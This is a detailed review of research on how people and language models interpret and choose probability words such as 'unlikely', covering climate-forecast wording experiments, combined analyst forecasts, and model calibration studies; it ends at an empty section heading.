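Experiment 4 had 497 participants, who each read two forecasts. They read either that warming of more than 2°C was unlikely or that warming of less than 2°C was likely. They also read either that a sea-level rise of less than 0.5 metres was unlikely or that a rise of more than 0.5 metres was likely. Participants expected more scientists to agree with the "likely" forecasts and thought those forecasts were based on better evidence. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for belief in climate change.

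In experiment 5, 802 people read one of four forecasts about 3°C of global warming, all attributed to the IPCC:

| Wording | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Own concern (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
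| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

This time "likely" did no better than "unlikely". The obvious difference is that the "likely" sentence in experiment 5 only negated the event with "not", while those in experiment 4 named the alternative directly, as a range of temperatures or sea levels. Juanchich and colleagues also suspect that the negation explains the result, but the two experiments used different forecasts and sources, so the comparison is rough. If they are right, replacing an "unlikely" statement with a "likely" statement of the opposite helps only when the opposite can be described without "not".

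The wording made a difference of about 40 percentage points in where people thought the sentence directed attention, but surprisingly, it did not change how concerned they were about climate change (last column of the table). On a four-point scale, average concern was 0.02 points lower for "unlikely" than for "a small probability". With about 200 people in each group, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points is improbable. One participant commented that the negative wording could itself cause alarm because it seemed to deny how serious the event was. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that the two wordings may worry people for different reasons.

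Experiment 6 did find an effect on concern, but after reading that comment, the researchers had changed the question from how concerned participants were to how much concern and action the statement was meant to trigger. People thought "unlikely" was meant to trigger less, for both temperature and rainfall and at both emission levels. This was the most dependable effect in the experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that readers notice when a writer is playing down a risk but don't necessarily become less worried. They don't support the broader claim in the paper's discussion that "unlikely" projections consistently reduced concern.

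### How the wording could have these effects

The oldest explanation is that the phrase first draws attention to reasons for the event or against it, as in the flood task. Reasons for a flood then make it easier to imagine and worth preparing for, while reasons against it make it easier to dismiss. The table for experiments 1 and 2 shows very strong evidence for the first step. The later steps are less certain. The results for Marianne's treatment and the landslide game fit them, but in experiment 5 attention shifted a great deal and concern did not change.

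Probability and direction tend to go together across the whole vocabulary, but the number can't account for the difference between "unlikely" and "a small possibility", which have similar numbers and mostly bring opposite reasons to mind. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, tested whether a phrase's direction can be predicted from its numerical meaning. Most official tables use negative terms only for low probabilities, so "unlikely" may still make people think of reasons against an event partly because the event is improbable.

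Another explanation is that speakers often use a negative phrase to correct an estimate they think is too high. In a 2010 study by Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert, participants more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" if the earlier estimate had been 50%, and as "a chance" if it had been 10%. Similarly, a 60% probability was "probable" if it had risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it had fallen from 90%. Teigen compares this to a glass of water, which people tend to call half full if someone is filling it and half empty if it was full before.

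Because of this habit, a listener who hears an event called "unlikely" can infer that somebody else has probably suggested it will happen. At a round-table of climate scientists, that would most naturally be another scientist, which would explain why so many participants heard disagreement. The same habit explains why some sentences sound odd. Teigen's example is "It is quite doubtful that you will miss the train", which seems to imply that you were hoping to miss it.

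The remaining explanation concerns which values people call unlikely. In experiment 2, the graph showed the rises projected by 200 climate models, which were between 50 and 90 centimetres. When asked to complete a sentence containing "unlikely", 60% of people picked a value that none of the models had produced. Misreading the graph doesn't explain this, because the 86% of participants who answered three questions about it correctly picked such values as often as those who made mistakes.

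Teigen's lecture gives a related example with "likely". He and his colleagues showed people a range of possible costs for a highway. The middle band, 100 to 110 million dollars, had a 16% chance, and 79% of participants called costs in that band likely. Few said the same of the bands at the far ends, which also had a 16% chance. The participants seem to have judged whether a value was typical and paid little attention to its probability.

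If people use "unlikely" for values at or beyond the extremes of the data, they may also interpret it that way when others use it. A scientist who calls 3°C of warming unlikely would then seem to mean that no model predicts it. Readers could conclude that little evidence supports the 3°C forecast, even if the scientist meant that about one model in five predicts it.

Juanchich and colleagues offer only weak evidence for this link. In experiment 2, 46% of people who picked a value outside the projections thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 30% of those who picked a value inside them. But these figures combine the "unlikely" and "small possibility" groups, and people who read "unlikely" were more likely both to pick an outside value and to think the scientist disagreed. If the two answers were unrelated within each group, the combined percentages would still be about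 44% and 30%. The wording alone would therefore produce almost the same difference, whether or not one judgment leads to the other.

### Why two advisers who say "unlikely" push a listener lower

When two financial analysts both say that a stock is "rather unlikely" to rise, many people conclude that a rise is even less likely than either analyst suggested. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2021) reports eight studies of this effect, with 7,334 participants. People typically average the forecasts when advisers give numbers. When advisers use words, people are more inclined to count the forecasts like votes, so they combine two forecasts of "likely" into "very likely".

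Mislavsky and Gaertig thought the direction of the shift depended on whether the probability was above or below 50%. But they had tested only versions of "likely" and "unlikely", which differ both in probability and in whether they are positive or negative. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre separated the two by adding "a chance", which is positive but fairly low, and "not completely certain", which is negative but higher. In their first study, 597 people rated a stock's prospects from 1 to 10 after reading one analyst's forecast, and rated them again after a second analyst said the same thing.

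| What both analysts said | Mean probability people gave the phrase | Change in rating after the second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Rather likely | 68% | +1.01 |
| A chance | 42% | +0.86 |
| Not completely certain | 52% | −0.52 |
| Rather unlikely | 27% | −0.66 |
| 60–70% likely | (number given) | +0.50 |
| 30–40% likely | (number given) | +0.55 |

The ratings moved in the direction the phrase pointed. People became more confident when two analysts saw "a chance", a phrase they put below 50%, and less confident when two were "not completely certain", a phrase they put slightly above 50%. Even a repeated forecast of 30–40% raised ratings, which fits other evidence that numbers tend to point towards the event.

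In a later study with 920 people, some participants judged each phrase separately, as a forecast about a different company, and others judged two phrases about the same stock together, so nobody had to revise an earlier rating of the same stock. "Rather unlikely" and "not completely certain" averaged 40% when people judged them separately, but people who saw both gave the stock a 33% chance. For the positive pair, "a chance" and "rather likely", the estimate rose from 50% to 54%.

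The effect appears on average, but many people don't show it. In the last study, participants had to answer with one of three phrases. When both analysts said "not certain", 88% of participants repeated "not certain", 9% chose something lower and 3% something higher. The effect was also hard to see when the same people rated two different forecasts in a row, because they mostly followed whichever analyst spoke last.

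Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre explain the effect with reference points. "Rather unlikely" suggests that the stock's chances are lower than someone might have thought, and a second analyst who uses a negative phrase seems to confirm it. Consistent with this, participants rated two analysts as agreeing when both used positive phrases or both used negative ones, even if the phrases suggested different probabilities. They rated the analysts as disagreeing when one said 30–40% and the other said 60–70%.

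Someone who hears from two advisers can reasonably move further from the starting probability than either adviser did. If a stock starts with an even chance of rising, and two analysts with separate evidence each arrive at 25%, each has found evidence that cuts the odds from 1:1 to 1:3. Combining the two pieces of evidence cuts the odds to 1:9, a 10% chance. If the stock instead starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9, an analyst who arrives at 25% has found evidence that triples the odds. Two such pieces of evidence multiply the odds by nine, to 1:1, a 50% chance.

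Two forecasts of 25% can together justify a conclusion of 10% or of 50%, depending on whether 25% is lower or higher than the starting point. Readers can't tell which from the number alone, but the wording can help. "Unlikely" suggests that the analyst has come down from a higher figure, and "a chance" suggests that the analyst has come up from a lower one.

The calculation works only if the analysts have separate evidence. If both read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing and the listener should stay at 25%. Mislavsky and Gaertig found no strong evidence that people's beliefs about shared or separate information explained their results. People may be following the direction of the words without asking where the advisers got their information.

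### Bias or sensible inference?

Researchers disagree about whether people make a mistake when they respond to direction. Those who think so argue that Marianne's chance of recovery is the same whether her doctor calls it "some possibility" or "quite uncertain", so she should get the same advice. They describe the effect of verbal probabilities as an unintended bias, and Juanchich and colleagues warn that the IPCC may be undermining its own message.

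The opposing argument is that speakers choose their words for a reason. A doctor who says "some possibility" probably thinks the treatment is worth trying, which is useful for the patient to know. Negative phrases may be especially informative because they are less common, so a speaker who uses one may well have chosen it deliberately. According to Teigen, the lists of phrases that researchers study typically contain two to three times as many positive terms as negative ones, and people favour positive terms even more when they describe chance events themselves. In his 2025 lecture, Teigen argued that language is "sometimes more efficient and precise than numbers" because words carry many other kinds of meaning.

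What listeners can infer from "unlikely" depends on why the speaker chose it. If speakers use it mainly to correct a higher estimate or discourage action, listeners are right to infer this. But Teigen and Brun found in 2003 that the choice can also depend on the surrounding sentence. Words like "some" and "several" led people to choose positive probability phrases, while "not all" led them to choose negative ones. People also preferred positive phrases when a problem gave the number of students a course would admit, and negative phrases when it gave the number the course would reject. A listener who takes such a phrase as the speaker's opinion may therefore be mistaking an effect of the wording for a judgment.

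Readers have even less reason to infer anything beyond a probability from "unlikely" when the writer follows an official table. An IPCC author who follows the panel's table uses the word for a 20% chance whether earlier estimates were higher or lower, and whether or not anyone disagrees. In experiment 5 the forecast came from the IPCC, which summarises evidence that scientists broadly agree on, yet people expected 17 fewer scientists in 100 to agree with it when it used "unlikely" than when it used "a small probability". People who knew of the IPCC responded in much the same way as those who didn't.

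This is the best evidence for calling the effect a bias, but the researchers did not tell participants that the wording followed a rule. People can have heard of the IPCC without knowing that it has a table of approved words. If they stopped inferring disagreement once they knew about the rule, their original inference would look like a sensible guess from incomplete information. If they still inferred it, "bias" would be the better description. The question about agreement also has no known correct answer, so it isn't clear whether readers of "unlikely" underestimated agreement or readers of "a small probability" overestimated it.

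Juanchich and colleagues gave practical advice in 2020 that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. They argued that words for uncertainty are "never completely neutral", so writers should consider which mistake would do more harm. They recommended positive phrases for climate hazards, where failing to act is the more harmful mistake, and suggested that negative phrases may suit settings such as criminal justice, where a false alarm can be worse. In their 2025 paper, they added that "unlikely" is a good choice for claims that people can safely disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

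Juanchich and colleagues predicted in 2020 that the effect would also reverse when the sentence names the safe outcome instead of the harmful one, but they did not test this. "It is unlikely that the flood defence wall will hold" directs attention to the wall failing, so it should make people more cautious than "there is a chance that the wall will hold".

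## Do language models read low-likelihood words as people do?

On average, language models give probability words much the same numbers as people do and rank them in the same order. The evidence that they do worse on negative words such as "unlikely" is weak. In the largest test, models rated both negative and positive words higher than people did, and the gap was about two percentage points larger for the negative words. Comparing the models with a different group of readers could easily remove or reverse that two-point difference.

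### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models included large commercial ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and small ones that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama3-8B. Each prompt contained one expression with no sentence around it. In one condition the model had to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. In the other it also had to give a reason in three or four sentences. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on every model. They left the randomness of the replies at each company's default setting, because that is what most users get. The defaults differ between companies, so a model's answers may have varied a lot because its setting was higher.

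The human figures are Mosteller and Youtz's averages from 1990. The models' estimates were close to these averages and barely varied for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", a positive word, which averaged about 51% among the models and about 37% among people. Estimates for "possible" also varied the most, both between models and between repeated trials of the same model. People also disagree more about "possible" than about "unlikely".

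Smithson and colleagues tested whether people's answers vary more for negative words than for positive ones. Petridis and colleagues did not test this for language models. Their result about negative words concerns the models' average readings.

### What the gap between "unlikely" and "likely" can show

Petridis and colleagues calculated the complementarity gap, the sum of two opposites' average readings minus 100, for the four pairs in their list, using the answers without explanations:

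| Pair | Gap for models | Standard deviation across models | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | 2.9 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | 6.9 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | 5.4 | −15 |

The models' averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96%, and people's add up to 85%. By this measure the models treat the two words more symmetrically than people do.

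A model's readings can be symmetric without being accurate, though. The gap would be zero for a model that read the two words as 45% and 55%, and also for one that read them as 5% and 95%. When the two readings don't add up to 100%, the gap also can't show which word is responsible.

Subtracting the human gap from the model gap is more informative, because the 100s cancel and leave the difference between models' and people's numbers for "unlikely" plus the same difference for "likely". The total is 10.7 points for this pair and 7.3 points for "improbable" and "probable". On average across the four words, models gave numbers about 4.5 points higher than people did.

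Individual models differ a good deal from this average. For "unlikely" and "likely", the standard deviation across models is larger than the average gap. If the 19 gaps followed a bell curve, about four models would have a positive gap, meaning their readings of the two words would add up to more than 100%.

### A difference of two points

Petridis and colleagues tested whether the excess differed between negative and positive words, which the totals above don't show. It was about 2.1 points larger for the negative words. If they calculated this from the same four words, as their description suggests, the models were about 5.5 points above people on "unlikely" and "improbable" and about 3.4 points above on "likely" and "probable".

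The statistical support for this asymmetry is borderline. A paired t-test across the 19 models gave p = .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. A rank-based test, which is less affected by a few extreme models, gave p = .067. The median difference was only 0.9 points, so for half of the models the asymmetry was less than one point or ran the other way. A couple of unusual models could account for much of the average. For example, 17 models with a difference of 0.9 points and two with 12 would average 2.1. Petridis and colleagues report that two small models, Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, deviated most from the human averages, but they don't list the asymmetry for each model.

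When the models also had to explain their answers, the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant. It shrank in 13 of the 19 models, and the evidence for this change (p = .006) was stronger than the evidence for the asymmetry itself, because comparing each model with itself removes the large differences between models that make the overall average uncertain. The count alone is weak evidence, since a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would arise by chance about one time in six. The low p-value also reflects the sizes of the changes, and the larger ones were mostly reductions.

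When the models explained their answers, their averages still did not fall to the human averages. Each model's answers for a given word usually became more consistent, most clearly for "very unlikely", but some of the small models moved further from people on "possible" and "probable". Explaining may therefore make a model more consistent without making it agree more with other models or with its users.

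Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions" in their abstract, but the figures support the more cautious description in the body of the paper, "suggestive rather than established".

They also warn that the upward shift could mislead users. If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than a patient does, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will infer a lower risk than the model's estimate. This assumes that a model writes "unlikely" for the same probabilities it assigns to the word when reading, which needs a separate test. The shift, about five points, is also small compared with the disagreement among human readers. The standard deviation for "unlikely" was 11 points in Kucharski's quiz and 21 points among the readers of intelligence forecasts whom Wintle and colleagues studied.

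### Changing the human benchmark

All of these comparisons subtract the same human averages from every model's estimates. If the human average for "unlikely" is two points too low, every model's excess on that word is two points too high, and adding more models won't correct the error. The p-values don't account for this uncertainty.

Other human data give quite different gaps. The table below compares four of them with the models' gap of −4.3 for "unlikely" and "likely". The last column again sums the models' excess on the two words, which was +10.7 with the 1990 averages.

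| Human readings | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Gap for people | Models' combined excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, pooled from earlier studies | 19.8% | 65.5% | −15 | +10 |
| Thimons, quiz without sentences | 19% | 73% | −8 | +4 |
| Budescu and colleagues, in sentences (medians) | 33% | 67% | 0 | −4 |
| Wintle and colleagues, in sentences | 29% | 73% | +2 | −6 |

A negative total means that the models must have rated at least one of the two words lower than people did. So the finding that models read both words too high holds only in comparison with some groups of people. The claim that models are more symmetrical than people also fails, because the readers in the last two rows were closer to perfect symmetry than the models were.

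The two-point asymmetry depends even more on the choice of benchmark. The quiz participants and the forecast readers studied by Wintle and colleagues both gave "likely" an average of 73%, but the quiz participants gave "unlikely" 19% and the forecast readers gave it 29%. Switching the benchmark from the quiz participants to the forecast readers therefore lowers the models' excess on "unlikely" by ten points and leaves their excess on "likely" unchanged. That ten-point change is about five times as large as the effect that Petridis and colleagues were trying to measure.

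Whether people see the word alone or in a sentence seems to account for much of this. Wintle's participants read "unlikely" as 22% on its own and 29% in the intelligence statements. A model that read it as 25% would be three percentage points above these participants for the word alone and four below them for the statements.

Petridis and colleagues gave the models words without context, so the fairer comparison is with people who also read the words without context. In that comparison, the models assign higher probabilities than people do. But users meet "unlikely" in sentences about drugs, files or investments. Researchers need to give a model and its users the same sentence to find out whether they understand it alike.

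Petridis and colleagues also worry about their benchmark because people may have changed how they use these words since 1990. There is little sign of this for "unlikely" on its own. The studies that Duan and colleagues pooled go back to 1967, and their average of 19.8% is within a percentage point of the recent quiz's. The average for "likely" was 7.5 points higher in the quiz, but this may not be a change over time, because the quiz participants were also unusually well educated.

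### Earlier tests of GPT-4

In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) gave people and OpenAI's GPT-4 the same contexts. They asked GPT-4 and 50 participants at New York University what probability an adviser would be trying to convey with each of 23 phrases. For half of the participants, the adviser was a financial consultant discussing whether a client's investments would rise. For the other half, it was a doctor discussing whether a drug would cause a headache. GPT-4 answered in both contexts.

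Overall, GPT-4 disagreed with the participants slightly less than a typical participant disagreed with the others. There was still a pattern in the differences. Leaving out one outlying phrase in each context, Maloney and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the median human reading to GPT-4's:

- Investments: human reading = 1.6 + 0.833 × GPT-4's reading
- Headaches: human reading = 11.4 + 0.825 × GPT-4's reading

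Where GPT-4 gave a phrase 20%, the lines of agreement suggest that people would give it about 18% for investments and 28% for headaches. In the headache context, the lines cross at about 65%. GPT-4 gave lower numbers than people below that point and higher numbers above it, so its readings were more extreme at both ends. Petridis and colleagues instead found an upward shift.

These estimates come from lines fitted to all the phrases, so they don't measure "unlikely" on its own. The main analysis also used a single run of GPT-4. When Maloney and colleagues compared the two groups of people directly, they found no reliable difference between the contexts, so the change of sign may partly be chance. The two contexts, a welcome rise in investments and an unwelcome headache, also differed in both topic and desirability.

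Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared several models with a survey of 123 people. They inserted 17 phrases into short sentences, such as one about a rival company launching first, and asked each model for the probability of the event. For GPT-4, the median differed from the human median by these amounts:

| Phrase | Difference in medians (percentage points) |
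|---|---|
| Likely | 15 |
| Probable | 10 |
| Unlikely | 10 |
| We doubt | 10 |
| Little chance | 10 |
| About even | 0 |
| Highly likely | 0 |
| Almost certain | 0 |

GPT-4 differs less from the human median on "unlikely" than on "likely", the opposite of what we would expect if negative words were the source of its trouble. It also differs from the human medians by the same amount on "little chance" and "unlikely", although only "unlikely" has a negative prefix.

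GPT-4 read "likely" as a higher probability than people did. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an April 2026 article from the researchers' institute, puts people's reading at roughly two thirds and GPT-4's at closer to four fifths. Kejriwal's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) gives similar figures of 65% and 80%. Ballon also reports that readings differed significantly for 13 of the 17 phrases. The study's 2024 preprint, since published in the journal *npj Complexity*, had counted 12 for GPT-4 and 11 for GPT-3.5. Although GPT-3.5 is the older and weaker model, its readings were often closer to people's.

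The direction of the difference is less clear for "unlikely", because the preprint gives only its size. Kejriwal and Ballon each describe a case in which a model means a higher probability by "unlikely" than its reader assumes, involving a drug's side effect and a market downturn respectively. Both cases are hypothetical, and neither author gives a measured figure for the word. If GPT-4's reading was ten points higher than people's, it shifted both words upwards, as the models tested by Petridis and colleagues did. If it was ten points lower, its readings were more extreme than people's, as Maloney and colleagues found. A reader whom the model tells that harm is unlikely could underestimate the risk it means if its reading is higher than people's, and overestimate it if its reading is lower.

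The language of the prompt made a much larger difference for the negative phrase "we doubt". GPT-4's median differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-3.5's by 65. ERNIE-4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, was also 40 points away from the English-language survey on this phrase. One possible reason is that the common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", which nearly reverses the meaning of the sentence. If so, the differences come from the translation, not from how the models handle negative wording.

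Duan and colleagues report much larger differences, but their values for GPT-4o reflect whether its own answers were correct. On a set of science questions, their method assigned GPT-4o 0% for "likely" and 35.5% for "very likely", compared with 65.5% and 85.3% for people. These results aren't evidence that GPT-4o would read "likely" as 0% in somebody else's sentence.

### When a model already has an opinion

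Tang and colleagues asked the model for its own estimate of the event's probability after giving it the sentence. A model could reasonably combine the hedge with prior information about the event. Given the sentence "The film festival is unlikely to attract a large audience," for example, a model might give a higher probability than it otherwise would because festivals usually attract one. That would be sensible reasoning about the festival, but the answer would be a poor measure of what "unlikely" means.

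In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) separated the two by asking about a speaker's belief. A typical item stated that Maria believes it is unlikely that her boss has two pets, and asked for the probability from Maria's point of view. The researchers used 14 expressions and began with statements that nobody could check, which they gave to 94 people in the United States and to ten models.

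On these statements, seven of the ten models agreed with the human answers better than individual people did. The score was the chance that an answer matched a randomly chosen participant's. GPT-4 scored 24% and the average person scored 18%. The highest possible score was 28%, which required always giving the most popular answer. GPT-4 scored well partly because its answers hardly varied. The middle half of its answers to a given expression spanned about one point on average, compared with 15 points for people. A model can therefore be close to the average reader while poorly reflecting how much readers differ.

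GPT-4 did not score worse on the negative expressions either. It matched a random participant 38% of the time on "very unlikely" and 20% on "very likely". This doesn't show that it understood "very unlikely" better, because the score depends on how much people agreed with each other, and at least 38% of them must have chosen the same number for that phrase. In this study, people's most common answers for "very unlikely" and "very likely" added up to 100%, which is another sign that human readings aren't always as lopsided as the 1990 averages suggest.

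The researchers then used trivia statements, half of them true and half false. One false statement named Tintoretto as the painter of the *Mona Lisa*. Maria's hedge should mean the same whether or not she is right, but the six best models' numbers for the same expressions averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. The difference was much smaller for people. Nine of the models also showed the effect with 400 school science statements, with average differences of about 6 to 17 points. The exception was Gemma 2B, a small model that had also done poorly on the basic task.

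The size of the effect depended on the expression. Belem and colleagues report a difference of 49.5 points for "possible" and about 6 points for "uncertain". In their graphs, a model's own opinion also seems to interfere more with positive expressions such as "likely" than with negative ones such as "unlikely", which is the opposite of what we would expect if models were especially weak with negative words.

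Belem and colleagues illustrate the problem with two headlines written by ChatGPT. It was given one passage in which scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and another in which scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chance of autism. ChatGPT wrote that the climate scientists "conclude" their claim, but that the vaccine study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked separately, it agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim. The weaker vaccine headline may do less damage because the claim is false, but it reports the imaginary scientists' belief less faithfully.

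The same could happen with a claim about harm. Suppose a toxicologist writes that a food additive is unlikely to damage the liver, and a manufacturer asks a model to turn her report into a table of percentages. The model should enter the percentage she meant, regardless of its own estimate of the risk. The trivia results suggest that a model confident that the additive is harmless would enter a lower number than a model confident that it is dangerous. If the difference were 7 points, the first might enter 16% and the second 23%.

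If the toxicologist had instead written that liver damage is "likely", the distortion could be larger and more dangerous. A model that wrongly treated the additive as safe would understate her warning, and people relying on the table would see a lower risk without knowing that the model had changed it. If the model instead overstated a risk because it treated the product as dangerous, they could abandon something safe.

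The effect could be weaker for real claims about harm than for trivia. The models in this experiment could nearly always identify whether the trivia was true, but they may not lean strongly either way on a claim about a new additive. Belem and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, between April and June 2024. The 2026 study by Petridis and colleagues covers newer models, but it tested the words alone, without claims for the models to judge, so it can't show whether the problem has gone away.

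### Answers at the wrong end of the scale

Some models occasionally gave answers at the wrong end of the scale. In preliminary tests, Petridis and colleagues noticed models treating higher numbers as lower probabilities, so they defined 0, 50 and 100 in the prompt and added that a higher number always means more likely.

This did not fully solve the problem in the smallest models. When GPT-5.4-nano had to explain its reading of "impossible", some of its answers were correctly near zero. In others it answered 50% because it had no further context, and in at least one it gave an argument for 90%. The mistakes varied from trial to trial, so the model had not simply learned the wrong meaning.

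GPT-OSS-20B, a small downloadable model from OpenAI, made a different mistake on "certain" and "almost certain". In several trials it estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing, and in one of these it answered 1%. Someone who saw only the numbers would wrongly conclude that the model had reversed the scale.

These mistakes don't seem to come from missing the "un-" in "unlikely", as a hurried person might. The models made them with "certain" as well as "impossible", and made them when required to write out their reasoning, which should help if haste were the cause.

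GPT-4 also gave two outlying answers in Maloney and colleagues' study. In the headache context it first read "not certain" as 95%, but when the researchers repeated the task four times, its answers were close to people's. It read "low risk" as 10% in the headache context but 85% in the investment context, explaining that a low-risk investment has a high chance of increasing in value. That is a reasonable description of an investment, but the question was about the probability of a rise, and participants gave a much lower number. It is easy to make this mistake when "risk" is applied to a gain. The researchers did not repeat the investment task, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4 would have read the phrase the same way again.

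Rare reversals can distort an average based on only ten trials. If a model reads "impossible" as 0% nine times and 90% once, its average is 9%, which looks like a modest upward bias even though nine of the ten answers were right. Reversals raise the averages for low-likelihood words and lower those for high-likelihood words, so they could look like a bias on negative words. Reporting each model's median, or counting its reversals separately, would distinguish a model that always reads "unlikely" a little too high from one that usually reads it correctly but occasionally takes it to mean "likely".

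## Do language models choose low-likelihood words consistently?

Some large commercial models choose probability words very consistently when a prompt gives them a number or data, but many small models don't. In one test, GPT-5.4 repeated its choices so reliably that it can't have been noticeably less consistent with "unlikely" than with "likely". For the other models, researchers haven't reported separate results for low and high probabilities.

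### Reading a word and writing it

A model that interprets "unlikely" as 25% when reading may not use the word for 25% risks when writing. Suppose it uses "a small chance" for risks between 20% and 40% and "unlikely" for risks between 5% and 20%. The risks it describes as "unlikely" might then average about 12%. A user who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% would overestimate those risks, but someone comparing that 20% with the model's 25% interpretation would conclude that the user underestimates what the model means.

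So the reading data from Petridis and colleagues can't confirm their warning that users will underestimate the risks a model calls unlikely. Other studies have the same limit. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) examined how chatbots interpret words for medical risk such as "rare" and "common". Its results don't show when chatbots use those words themselves. To find out, researchers have to start from a known probability and record the word the model picks.

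### Nine models choosing among seven words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this with simulated predictions. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on). The model had to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases from the IPCC's scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also had to pick a phrase for how uncertain the prediction was.

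The researchers drew the estimates from beta distributions with ten different peaks, from 5% to 95%, and ten levels of precision. They repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures in each of six settings, for a total of 60,000 prompts per model. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. The lists were fairly easy to summarise, because even the most scattered had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points.

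The consistency score is the share of answer pairs that match across ten repeats of a prompt. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If a model answers "unlikely" nine times and "very unlikely" once, 36 of the pairs match and the score is 0.80.

The calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities. It compares pairs of predictions that the model described with different words and calculates how often the one with the stronger word had the higher peak, counting ties as half. It then multiplies the result by log(number of words used) / log(7), which penalises models that leave words unused.

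| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Consistency alone is a poor guide to quality, because a model that called everything "unlikely" would score 1.00 for consistency and 0 for calibration. DeepSeek-R1-7B nearly always repeated its answer, but its answers were only weakly related to the data.

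A model can also get a low calibration score because it uses few of the available words, even if it uses them consistently. A model that used only three of the seven words, but always in the right order, would score 0.56, almost the same as GPT-4.1-mini, which did rely on a narrow set of words. Users of such a model may still be unable to tell a 5% risk from a 25% one. The penalty for using few words also helps explain why calibration improved slightly at higher temperatures even though the models became less consistent, since more random output includes a wider range of words.

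The models did worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. None scored above 0.40 for calibration on this task, and most stuck to phrases such as "somewhat certain". This is partly understandable because the differences in spread were small. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured it against the variance of each distribution instead.

### Do the models overstate or understate risk?

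A model can put its words in perfect order and still use them for the wrong probabilities. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared each choice with a reference value for the word, taken from the IPCC and earlier work on risk communication. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. A model that always answered "about as likely as not" would be off by about 25 points, so most of the other models did about the same or worse.

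All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only one point. Petridis and colleagues feared the opposite. If a model describes a 15% risk with a word that officially means 30%, a reader who knows the official scale will overestimate the risk.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the overstatement is an average over the whole scale. A model that favours fairly strong words will overstate small risks a lot and may understate near-certainties. The researchers don't give the error for "unlikely" itself, and ordinary readers don't follow the IPCC's definitions closely. But so far, the evidence on how models write doesn't support the claim that their users underestimate risk.

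The models' errors seem to come from difficulty choosing a word for a known probability, rather than from misjudging the list of numbers. When the researchers put the peak and precision of each distribution directly in the prompt, no model improved, and several small ones got slightly worse.

### Low probabilities and high stakes

The results don't include separate figures for low and high probabilities, but GPT-5.4's average consistency across both rounds to 1.00. Half of the simulated predictions were below 50%, and the three phrases available for them were all forms of "unlikely". Even if all of GPT-5.4's inconsistent answers had been about these predictions, its consistency on them would still have been at least 0.99.

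This applies to one model choosing from a fixed list. The list had no positive phrase for a low probability, such as "a small chance", so the experiment can't show whether the negative wording of "unlikely" makes a difference.

The stakes had no systematic effect. The high-stakes settings were floods, cancer and a severe allergic reaction to a drug. Gambling counted as medium stakes, and restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights as low. The setting changed some models' scores, but not in a common direction, and GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' comparison by stakes doesn't support the suggestion in their discussion that models may use more cautious language about medicine and floods.

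All three high-stakes events in that comparison were harms, while winning a bet and seeing the northern lights are welcome, so an effect of high stakes could have cancelled out an effect of bad news. Stakes may also affect whether a model answers at all. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that Jackson and colleagues found models less likely to explain a probability when the medical scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

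### From a number to a word and back

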